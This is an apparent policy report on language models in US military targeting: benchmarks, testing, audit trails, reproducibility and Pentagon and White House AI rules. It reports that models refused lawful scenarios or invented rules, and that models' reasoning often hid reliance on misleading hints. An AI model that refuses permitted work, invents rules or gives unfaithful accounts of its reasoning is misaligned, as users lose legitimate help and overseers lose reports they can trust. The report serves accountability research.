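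The test closest to targeting is *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked them to write a plan in their own words. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the applicable legal rules 92 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85 percent. Three models small enough to run on a laptop followed them 31 to 38.5 percent of the time. Most violations happened because the model did not identify that a rule applied. Having the models reason step by step before answering raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average.

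Conflicting intelligence lowered performance more than missing intelligence did. When the researchers removed 40 percent of the information, Claude's score for the tactical quality of its plans fell from 0.84 to 0.74. When they replaced the same share with contradictory reports from seemingly credible sources, it fell to 0.48. The models tended to follow one report and ignore the other. An analyst faces the same kind of conflict when a recent photograph contradicts an old database entry. If a summary resolves the conflict without mentioning it, the analyst has no reason to check again.

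Small differences between the models' scores mean little, because three AI models did the grading and all three were also being tested. They used checklists written by military lawyers. In a check of 27 cases, their grades matched those of human experts 85 to 93 percent of the time.

Refusals are a separate problem. GPT-5.4 Pro declined 18.4 percent of the scenarios. The three leading commercial models all refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused equally violent scenarios set in the former Soviet Union. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark based on military doctrine, also found that some models turn down lawful requests and others invent rules to justify an action. It found models better at picking out facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at judging proportionality. This supports using models to flag possible problems for a lawyer, but gives little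 support for letting them write the legal assessment.

### How the Pentagon tests

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes the main stages of testing. In developmental testing, contractors and government engineers look for design faults before production or deployment. In operational testing, government testers check whether the system works in realistic conditions. Operational testing matters most for a targeting assistant. If CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence and it did not, testing the software alone would not have revealed the misunderstanding.

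In 1983 Congress created an independent office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to oversee operational tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop any work the law did not require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that its civilian posts fell from 126, about 20 of them vacant, to 30, and that Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a USNI News report of an 80 percent cut to the office's budget.

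The office has since recovered slightly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the department had cancelled or merged some. Remaining staff told GAO they were covering fields they did not know well, and that the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive systems with undocumented faults.

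It is hard to say how much this affected Maven. The office must by law approve operational test plans for major acquisition programmes, but a language model that an integrator swaps into an existing platform may not count as one. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February the office oversaw 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no entry for Maven among its department-wide or Army programmes, though Maven became a program of record only after the year the report covers. In it, the office also called for sustained investment in facilities for testing AI and other new technologies.

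In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, by early October. The order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also called for plans for an AI test range, if money was available. Kane and Chaudhry object that it put no office in charge of making sure the technology is reliable and directed no funding to the work. They are right about the task as a whole, but Trump told the Secretary of War to act through the director of the National Security Agency in preparing the methods. The agencies have to publish the methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never learn what tests a model has to pass.

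### What thirty days allows

The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting a new model leaves time for a lot of automated testing. A team can run thousands of stored questions through the new model, compare its answers with the previous model's, try to make it leak secrets, and check that it works with the platform.

The 30-day target does not leave enough time to prepare the test questions. Li and colleagues needed three to five hours to verify and annotate each of their scenarios. To be 95 percent confident that an assistant misreports fewer than one target file in 1,000, the Pentagon would, by a standard statistical rule, have to test it on about 3,000 independent cases without a single failure. At four hours each, preparing those cases would take 12,000 hours, or a month's work for about 75 people. Testers could reuse an existing collection for every new model, as long as suppliers never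 saw it and so could not train on it. The 30-day target is therefore much more reasonable for a department that already has the test material.

A month leaves little time for operational testing. Staff may check all of a new model's output in the first week and very little by the fourth, and automated tests cannot detect that change. Testers would need to watch trained staff use the model at a realistic workload for long enough to see their habits form.

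### The cost of waiting

Slow testing does harm too, if it leaves troops with worse tools. GAO found in 2025 that 79 major weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, by which time any language model would be obsolete. Hegseth said some of DOT&E's work was redundant and slowed fielding. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former officials said the cuts to DOT&E could speed up fielding, at the risk of losing independent oversight. But GAO warns against blaming testers for delays, since tests often only expose plans that were unrealistic from the start.

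Real use also reveals faults that laboratory tests miss, such as the flickering labels that discouraged analysts in Somalia from using the first Maven algorithms. GAO recommends testing in short, repeated rounds with feedback from users, and DOT&E plans to draw on data from new systems' early operational use.

This is a good argument for releasing software early to people who can recover from its mistakes, but a much weaker one for targeting. CENTCOM improved Maven after the strike on Minab, too late for the children killed there. The Pentagon could get most of the benefit of early use by releasing a new model to logistics staff first. In targeting, it could run the model alongside the existing process for some weeks, recording and comparing its answers without showing them to anyone choosing targets.

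### What would justify accepting a targeting assistant?

The evidence would have to cover the whole configured system, including the model version, standing instructions, retrieval software and documents. Jensen and colleagues also recommend this, because a model with its own instructions and tools may behave differently from the basic version they tested.

Test files should come from real targeting work, with the truth about each site established independently. Many should contain the kinds of problems that get civilians killed, such as an outdated entry, two sources that disagree or a clinic beside a barracks. The warehouse in the invented case would make a good test item. To pass, a summary would have to give the file's date and mention the newer images of the workshop. A summary that said the building "is used to store munitions" would fail, however good the rest was. Testers should request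 each summary several times in different words, and report the worst results as well as the average.

They would then have to test the people using it. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) argues that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a decision-support tool, partly because models can be confidently wrong. One group of analysts could work through the files with the assistant and another without it, both at a wartime pace and with planted errors. If the first group approved a larger share of the wrong targets, the assistant would have failed, even if its summaries were more accurate than the analysts' own. The second group would also supply the human baseline that Drinkall and Jensen lacked, which is needed to tell whether respecting the law 92 percent of the time is better or worse than a tired staff officer would do.

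A replacement model should have to pass testing again before anyone relies on it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* adds that agencies should monitor a system while it runs and be able to shut it off as soon as it goes wrong. For targeting, that means keeping the previous model, or a way of working without a model, ready for use.

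A named official should set the pass mark for a model's test before the results come in. If a strike goes wrong, an inquiry could then find out what error rate the department had accepted and who accepted it.

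## Can anyone reconstruct afterwards why a target was chosen?

Testing can show how often a targeting assistant makes mistakes, but an inquiry into why it was wrong about one building needs an audit trail, a stored record from which someone else can reconstruct the decision. There may not even be a record of whether the military used AI, as with the 2024 strikes in Iraq.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends keeping approvals, and the reasons for them, in the same time-ordered record as the technical data. Otherwise investigators have to reconstruct what happened from configuration files and old emails. The paper's examples are a bank and a hospital, but its list of what to record adapts easily to a target nomination.

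### What the trail must hold

| Item | Question it answers | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Which model wrote the text, and how much randomness did its settings allow? | Remedy: nobody can find other nominations the same version helped to write |
| Standing instructions | What had the integrator or the command told the model to do? | Attribution: a bad instruction looks like a bad model |
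| The analyst's request | What did the analyst ask for? | Attribution: a bad question looks like a bad answer |
| Documents retrieved, with their dates | What evidence did the model have, and how old was it? | Explanation, and remedy, because the faulty entry stays in the database |
| Full output | What could the reviewers have read? | Explanation |
| Human edits | Which words came from a person? | Attribution |
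| Time spent reviewing, and files opened | Did anyone check? | Consequence: there is little evidence of either care or neglect |
| Approver's identity and reasons | Who decided, and on what grounds? | Attribution, explanation and consequence |

The integrator or the command places the standing instructions ahead of every request, and the analyst normally doesn't see them. The retrieval record should also list documents that the search found but did not pass to the model, since a newer report may be among them. Review time is the weakest evidence here, because a file can sit open on a screen while the analyst does something else. It is still useful at the extremes, since an analyst who had a 30-page file open for only eight seconds can't have read it.

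### One nomination, two records

If the platform had kept a complete record in the invented case of the warehouse that had become a textile workshop, the record would show that the analyst asked for two-line summaries of 40 candidate targets at 02:14. It would identify the exact model and its settings. It would also contain the standing instructions, which told the model to leave out source details to save space, and show that an engineer at the integrator wrote them and a named staff officer accepted them.

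The search found two documents about the building, the nine-year-old file and a four-month-old imagery report showing the workshop's sign. The software passed on only the old file, which it ranked higher. The model wrote that the warehouse "is used to store munitions", and the analyst changed nothing. The summary was on the analyst's screen for 35 seconds, and neither the analyst nor the lawyer opened the file. The commander approved the target at 05:50 and typed "munitions storage, supports resupply" as the reason.

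Investigators could establish most of the important facts in an afternoon. The analyst did not check, but the integrator's instruction had removed the date and its search setting had dropped the newer report. A staff officer had accepted that configuration, and the intelligence agency had let its file go out of date. Investigators could then search for every other nomination that used an old file when a newer one was available, and the command could suspend those targets the same day.

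If the platform had stored only the target's number, the commander's name and the time of approval, the state would be as responsible as before, and it could still apologise to the families and pay them. But the commander could honestly say that the staff had described a munitions store. The others might also be telling the truth: the analyst would remember reading a summary but not its wording, the agency would point out that its file carried a date, and the integrator would reply that its software returned what was in the library.

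The investigators cannot tell whether the analyst deleted a date or never saw one, so they have no sound basis for charging the analyst with dereliction or clearing them. They also cannot explain why the target was chosen. Because they cannot find the other nominations with the same fault, the command must either recheck its whole list or carry on as before.

A single missing item can mislead an inquiry about who was responsible, which can be worse than leaving the question unanswered. If the record held everything except the standing instructions, the missing date would look like the model's default behaviour, and the inquiry would blame the supplier for something the integrator had ordered.

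### Running the request again

Even the complete trail does not show why the model wrote what it did. Ojewale and colleagues concede that a log gives the order of events without proving that one caused another. The natural test is to give the model the same request and documents again and see whether it leaves out the date a second time.

The new answer may differ from the old one even at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the token it rates most probable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) traces much of this variation to batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers, and because computers round as they go, the order affects the total. With three-digit rounding, for example, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the machine adds from left to right, but to 101 if it adds the two small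 numbers first.

Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely, but one changed token can change the rest of the text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a test on OpenAI's models that fixed the random seed, the number that determines the random choices. Across thousands of answers, differences were rare and clustered at a few positions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. With the old file in its input, a model is unlikely to switch between "munitions" and "textiles", but it could easily switch between "is used" and "was listed in", which is the difference that mattered to the 31 people in the workshop.

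A language model can be made to give the same answer each time it receives the same input, but this slows it down. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab got identical answers from a small model in 1,000 consecutive runs, with a penalty of about 61.5 percent in throughput, the amount of work the hardware completes in a given time. A later project, LLM-42, enforces repeatability only for selected requests, so the slowdown depends on how many need it. A military command could require repeatability for target nominations but not for logistics slides.

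If the platform stored the original output, investigators have less need to reproduce it exactly and can use repeated runs to measure how often the error occurs. If the model drops the date in 480 out of 500 runs, the fault is systematic and testers should have found it, but they could reasonably have missed an error that occurs in only three. Investigators can also change one thing at a time, such as removing the instruction about source details, to see what produced the error.

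Asking the model for its reasons is much less reliable. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models trained to reason before answering acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had swayed one of 12 models. In 55.4 percent of them, the model's reasoning diverged from the answer shown to the user. The trail should therefore keep both the reasoning text and the answer, and investigators should treat both as leads to check.

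All these experiments need the original model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, a deployed Claude model cannot change on its own, and Anthropic can update it only by supplying a new model. A precise version number therefore identifies which model was running. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may silently switch to a new version under an old name, so a product name may not be enough to identify the model.

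Rerunning an old request requires a saved copy of the model version that answered it. It also requires the software that ran the model, because identical models have performed differently on different companies' servers. In March 2026, during the dispute, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. Anyone who later wanted to rerun requests from the first day of the war would need someone to have saved both the model and the software.

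### Records in several hands

The supplier knows the model best but can see very little of its classified use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed that Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told an appeals court in April that it had no visibility into its deployed models and no "kill switch" for them.

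Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported conflicting accounts earlier, while the two sides were still negotiating. One source said Anthropic could see enough to be confident users were following its policies, and another doubted it. In court, Anthropic had a motive to play down its access, because the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage a running model. But the government did not rebut the company's evidence, so the court's version is more reliable.

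OpenAI describes a different arrangement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company says it runs its own safety software in the classified cloud, has cleared staff involved, and can independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines, such as mass domestic surveillance. That could give an inquiry a second source of evidence about some kinds of misuse. It would probably not have helped with the warehouse, because there is no reason for software that checks for forbidden uses to flag an ordinary request to summarise a file.

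The cloud host and the integrator are better placed to keep records, if someone instructs them to. Amazon Web Services' public documentation, *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, states that logging of requests and answers is off by default. Once a customer turns it on, each entry holds the time, the caller, the model's identifier, the input and the output, but has no dedicated field for a person's edits, review time or reasons for approval. The caller recorded may be the platform's account rather than the analyst who typed the question.

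Palantir's platform can log prompts and trace a request through its steps, and customers can export the logs. But the company's *AIP observability* page says the execution history covers the past 30 days, and its *AIP security and privacy* page says outside companies hosting the models discard prompts and answers as soon as the model has finished. Both are general product pages, and the classified version of Maven may keep more or less. Under a 30-day limit, the record for a strike on 28 February would be gone by 30 March unless somebody had exported it. A command could prevent this by having any report of civilian harm automatically stop the deletion.

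The US Federal Records Act already forbids agencies to destroy records except under schedules approved by the National Archives. One general schedule lets them discard intermediary records, which staff create while producing a final record, but not records that provide evidence of decision-making. A summary that led to a strike appears to be such evidence. But a department might treat chat sessions as intermediary records and keep only the signed nomination, or the software might erase each session before anyone has decided which kind of record it is, as German described for secure systems generally.

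Classification makes it harder to put the surviving records together. The government divides its most sensitive intelligence into compartments, and a top secret clearance does not by itself give access to any of them. An investigator may be allowed to read the nomination but not the intercepted call behind it. A record that combines them takes on the classification of its most sensitive part, so the more complete it is, the fewer people may read it. One partial solution is to store the sensitive documents separately and list their dates, titles and identifiers in a less restricted index, where the date alone would have exposed the problem with the warehouse.

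### Better records and what they cost

Tamper-evident logs are the cheapest improvement. In the design Ojewale and colleagues propose, each entry carries a hash, a short code computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one used to compute the next entry's hash. Someone who controlled the entire log could recompute all the later hashes, so another organisation should keep regular copies of the latest one. The method cannot show whether an entry was true when it was written or whether events were left out.

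The same design lets organisations link their records without handing them over. An integrator could give the department a signed reference to a log entry and a hash of its contents. An inquiry that later obtained the entry could use the hash to check that it was the original. This reduces the security risk of a central archive, from which a foreign spy could learn what the United States knew about each target and how it knew.

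Storage is hardly an obstacle to keeping an audit trail. The Pentagon's reported peak for Maven, 20 billion tokens in a day, is about 80 gigabytes of text at four characters per token, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Images would take far more space, but the trail can link to the stored originals instead of copying them.

The main burden is the time people spend writing down their reasons. If each approval takes an extra 30 seconds, 1,000 nominations a day would add 500 minutes of work, about 3.5 percent of the time available to the ten reviewers in the earlier illustration. At 5,000 a day, it would take about 17 percent. Busy officers may also paste in the same phrase every time. A better rule might require a written reason only where the evidence is old or contradictory, or the building stands near a protected site, and let the software fill in the rest.

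Escrow would deal with the missing models. The department, or a body it trusts, would keep a sealed copy of every version used in targeting, along with its settings and the software that ran it. The supplier's main objection would be the risk of theft, since a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are among the supplier's most valuable property. But the deployed copy already sits on servers that Anthropic cannot reach, and keeping it there offline after retirement adds little risk. Somebody would also have to maintain hardware able to run it, perhaps for a decade if litigation is slow. Escrow does not slow down targeting, so it is easier to defend to a commander than another form to fill in.

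Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose a more ambitious redesign. They worry about what they call audit asymmetry, in which an operator depends on the supplier's documentation and cannot reconstruct why a model suppressed or changed an answer. In their design, commercial models are interchangeable parts of a system that the state owns. The state's software chooses which model gets a task, applies the rules, sends difficult cases to a person, and logs the model version, prompt, human interventions and outcome. It can keep a model at one version, return to an earlier one, or continue with reduced functions if a supplier withdraws.

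This would put most of the trail in one place, which is an advantage over the present division, although a state that held all the records could still refuse to show them to anyone. The system is also only a concept, which Wei and Shu did not build or test for the paper. They keep its internal methods secret, even though their proposal is about auditability. In Maven's case, the layer that they want the state to own belongs largely to Palantir. A source close to Palantir called swapping models simple, but a senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, so a military that wanted interchangeable models would have to pay for that in advance. Frequent swaps would also multiply the versions to test and store.

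Incident reporting would help suppliers and other commands learn about faults they cannot see. For example, if three headquarters each reported that a summary had presented old files as current, the reports together would reveal a pattern that no single unit could notice. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would create a repository for failures and near misses and require records of the data and logic used to select targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An enemy who obtained such a repository could use it to find the system's weaknesses, so the repository's managers would have to restrict access and remove operational details before sending a report to a supplier.

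People must also be willing to report their mistakes. An analyst who expects a court-martial for admitting they skipped a file will probably keep quiet. American aviation generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a system that NASA runs, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A military system could protect reports of near misses in the same way, and leave strikes that kill civilians to investigators who can recommend punishment.

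## What rules bind the departments that use these models?

Rules that the executive branch has written for itself largely determine whether a command tests a new model, keeps the records an inquiry needs or protects analysts who report mistakes. Some rules are much easier to set aside than others. Only Congress can repeal a statute. A presidential memorandum binds the agencies until a president withdraws it. A Pentagon directive or a secretary's memo binds the department's own staff, and the secretary can change or waive it.

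Most of the rules that apply to Maven are of the weaker kinds, and outsiders cannot enforce them. These rules can still matter in a court-martial, because a department regulation can create the duty that a charge of dereliction requires.

### The principles of 2020 and the plan of 2022

In a February 2020 memo, the secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. The department must take steps to minimise unintended bias. Relevant staff must understand the technology, and its methods and data sources must be open to audit. Each system must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses for as long as it is in service. People must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

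The fourth principle suits image recognition better than a general-purpose language model. A command could comply by approving a model for one task, such as summarising target files, and testing it on that task. The first principle makes "DoD personnel" responsible without specifying which ones, so it does little to establish who is accountable for a particular mistake.

The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of 2022 was more specific, assigning 64 lines of effort to particular offices. The military services and agencies had to find the people and resources for their share. According to GAO, appointing officials to lead the work was one of the first tasks they completed. An auditor can at least ask which office failed to do its share. GAO still found staffing and coordination problems in October 2026. But the Pathway is a plan for building safeguards, and it does not make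 any particular strike unlawful.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has more force inside the department. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Breaking Defense (2023) quoted an official explanation that the directive sets requirements but does not prohibit any particular weapon.

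Besides the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive requires realistic testing, legal review, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. These requirements cover both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected.

Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all agree before formal development begins. The weapon needs approval again before it goes into service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as operator-supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at crewed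 ships. If a later version has substantially different algorithms or intended targets, it must go through the review again.

The review under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 settles attribution better than any other rule here, because an investigator would know exactly which officials had approved the weapon. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires notice of such waivers by law. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

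### Why the directive misses a targeting assistant

A language model inside Maven does not have to go through the senior review. One reason is that the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems".

Even if the Pentagon decided that Maven was part of a weapon system, Maven would probably not need senior review, because semi-autonomous weapons do not need it. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that identifies potential targets, brings them to an operator's attention and ranks the selected ones, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select. That fairly describes a targeting assistant. Under the directive, an officer who approves 1,000 nominations has selected 1,000 individual targets, whether each approval took fourteen minutes or four seconds.

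CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would help by bringing the software under the rules on testing, legal review and auditable data, but the software would probably still count as semi-autonomous and so would not need senior approval. The testing rules require further checks when software changes after its first operational tests. These checks would presumably apply if an integrator swapped a new language model into the platform.

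To require senior review as well, the Pentagon would have to change what counts as an operator's selection. For example, it could count approving a target as selection only if the operator had first seen evidence from outside the system. Such a definition is difficult to draft because one broad enough to cover Maven might also cover a digital map. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing terms, which people routinely confuse. That might be enough if the update covered software that proposes or ranks targets but not software that only displays them.

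### Memorandum 25 and its framework

Another set of rules did cover decision-support systems for about 19 months. On 24 October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set out the memorandum's detailed requirements. The framework bound the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments wherever AI was part of a national security system, meaning a government system for military, intelligence or classified work.

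It prohibited nine uses, some of them only under certain conditions. Agencies could not use AI to infer someone's religion from biometric data alone, or to remove the human from steps critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The prohibition most relevant to targeting covered estimates, made before a strike, of civilian casualties and of whether any civilians were present. AI could produce these estimates only after rigorous testing and under the supervision of trained people who were responsible for them. Agencies also could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without clearly warning readers.

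The framework allowed a second category, "high-impact" uses, with conditions. This category covered AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to safety, human rights or several other interests. The framework listed uses presumed to meet this test, such as classifying a person as a suspected terrorist, which is close to what Lavender reportedly does. The list was not exhaustive. It did not include ranking buildings to bomb, but a ranking that largely determined what an officer approved would seem to qualify. The Pentagon could have argued that the officer's other evidence was the principal basis for the decision.

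By 22 April 2025, agencies had to follow a set of minimum practices for every high-impact use. They had to:

- weigh the expected benefits against the risks, and check the quality of the data the system ran on
- test the system in a realistic setting
- where practicable, obtain an evaluation from someone who had not helped to develop it
- train operators in how the system fails, and counter automation bias
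- establish who was accountable for decisions, and protect staff who reported unsafe uses.

The framework's data check might have led someone to find the outdated entry for the Minab school, but the framework was still formally in force at the time of the strike. It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever classed Maven as high-impact. Critics who want the framework restored have to explain why it would work better the second time.

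The White House framework also let an agency's chief AI officer waive a practice for up to a year, and renew the waiver, after explaining in writing why the practice would itself increase certain risks, seriously damage national security or unacceptably impede critical operations. The department head and the national security adviser had to be told of a waiver within three days. Each year the Pentagon had to publish the number of waivers it had granted, and agencies had to send the national security adviser an inventory of their high-impact uses. An inquiry could have used these records to find out who had agreed to skip a test.

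### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, while the framework was still in force, Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). It is an order to the department's leaders, and it cannot override a statute or a presidential memorandum. The strategy aims for an "AI-first" force. One of its seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

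The strategy sets the 30-day target for adopting new models and makes meeting it a primary criterion for buying them. It lists testing, certification, contracting and permission to run software on a network among the "blockers" that commanders should approach as if at war. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

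A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. For example, it cannot waive the law under which the Pentagon's independent testing office approves operational test plans for major programmes. The ethical principles, the Pathway and Directive 3000.09 are not in statutes. However, the directive reserves waivers of its senior review to the deputy secretary, and the strategy does not specify which procedure prevails. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as calling barriers in testing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

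The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board. Since August 2025 the same official has supervised the chief digital and AI officer, who oversees Responsible AI and used to report to the deputy secretary. This arrangement may make trade-offs quicker and better informed, but an AI officer who objected to a waiver would be objecting to a superior's board. Unlike the framework, the strategy's unclassified text does not require the board to give written reasons or publish a count of its waivers.

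The passage on Responsible AI, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", directs the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and to use models free of any usage policy that may limit lawful military applications. Contracts for AI services must include an "any lawful use" clause within 180 days. The older documents covered how the department tests, understands and controls its systems. Most of this passage covers what suppliers may build in or forbid, so a model could meet all its requirements and still omit the dates from target summaries.

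The strategy did not expressly repeal the 2020 principles, but it ordered the chief digital and AI officer to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy, so it is unclear how much the principles still matter in practice. Human Rights Watch feared that a January memo had removed the human-judgement standard in Directive 3000.09. If it meant this strategy, the unclassified text does not support that fear, because it never mentions the directive.

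### A close reading of NSPM-11

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, or NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026. It binds the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. The White House organised the policy in it around four pillars:

- *Adoption*: agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff.
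- *Adaptation*: they should draw on commercial and open-source technology from varied suppliers, and build their own where commercial products are unsuitable.
- *Assurance*: systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, must operate within the law and must go through testing. No supplier may be able to disable or alter one without the government's approval.
- *Accountability*: agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and must respect civil liberties and privacy law.

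Under the fourth pillar, commanders, directors and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable for ensuring that these obligations are met". The obligations are set out in the two preceding sentences, which limit censorship, bias and surveillance and protect Americans' rights. They do not include the law of war, although this is the sentence officials are most likely to cite after a strike like Minab. The omission does not allow departments to ignore civilians abroad, because other law already makes a commander responsible for an unlawful strike and the assurance pillar requires systems to comply with "applicable laws".

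Even on a generous reading, it only attributes responsibility. It does not require the responsible person to explain a decision, and it sets no penalty and offers nothing to those harmed. The memorandum ends by stating that it creates no right or benefit enforceable against the United States or its officials. Such disclaimers are routine, and the 2024 framework carried the same one, so repealing that framework did not deprive victims of any legal claim.

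NSPM-11 immediately repealed Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance," which includes the framework. It gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues rules for federal agencies, 90 days to write a replacement governance policy. Agencies' internal rules presumably stayed in place in the meantime, but the common minimum practices lapsed. A classified annex was due by the same deadline, so the public text would not contain all the rules.

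| Subject | 2024 framework (repealed) | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine, some conditional | Censorship, ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| AI estimates of civilian casualties | Only with rigorous testing and trained oversight | No specific rule |
| Intelligence based solely on AI | Warning to the reader | No specific rule |
| Human role in nuclear decisions | Required | Not mentioned |
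| Testing | Realistic tests before high-impact use; independent evaluation where practicable | General duty to test; standard methods to follow |
| Automation bias | Training and other measures against it | Training in AI's capabilities and limits |
| Exceptions | Written waivers of up to a year, renewable, with a published total | No waiver process for safeguards |
| Inventory | Annual, to the national security adviser | Reporting rules left to the governance policy |
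| Who answers | Agencies must establish accountability for each high-impact use | Commanders, directors and agency heads |
| Enforceable rights | None | None |

NSPM-11 left much of the detail to the governance policy, so the comparison is a little unfair. The memorandum requires that policy to stay as close as appropriate to the rules for ordinary federal systems. Those rules, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), still require risk management for high-impact AI, so the minimum practices could return in some form. The condition on casualty estimates is less likely to return through those rules, because civilian agencies have no reason to regulate such estimates.

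### The updates due in September

NSPM-11 also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and annual reviews thereafter. Tan described the update as still pending in late July, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported the early September deadline. No new version appears to have been published by early December, although the evidence is thin. Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* covered the department's latest plans for autonomy on 2 December without mentioning a new version. If the directive has not been updated, the 2023 version still applies.

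The delay matters more because of the new command Vincent describes. Hegseth announced it on 30 September to speed up the use of drones and other autonomous systems across the armed forces. Its planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and wrote that the secretary could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation. The department may be organising to field these weapons in large numbers before it has settled how officials will approve them.

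It is uncertain whether the updated governance policy or the updated annex exists yet. NSPM-11 does not require anyone to publish either one, so the lack of a public version would not prove that the drafters missed their deadline. For targeting, it would be most useful to know whether each update treats software that ranks targets as high-impact or as part of a weapon.

Congress could settle some of this by statute. In June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). If it became law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. But a statute would do more if it also specified what the approver must see, or required someone to test the system first.

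### Speed, command and suppliers

The administration argues that earlier rules slowed adoption while rivals built military AI with little regard for human oversight. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents NSPM-11 as a way to meet surging demand for the best systems while keeping them controllable and lines of responsibility clear. There is also a humanitarian argument for faster adoption. If newer models make fewer mistakes, keeping staff on old ones for a year while paperwork is completed could lead to more civilian deaths.

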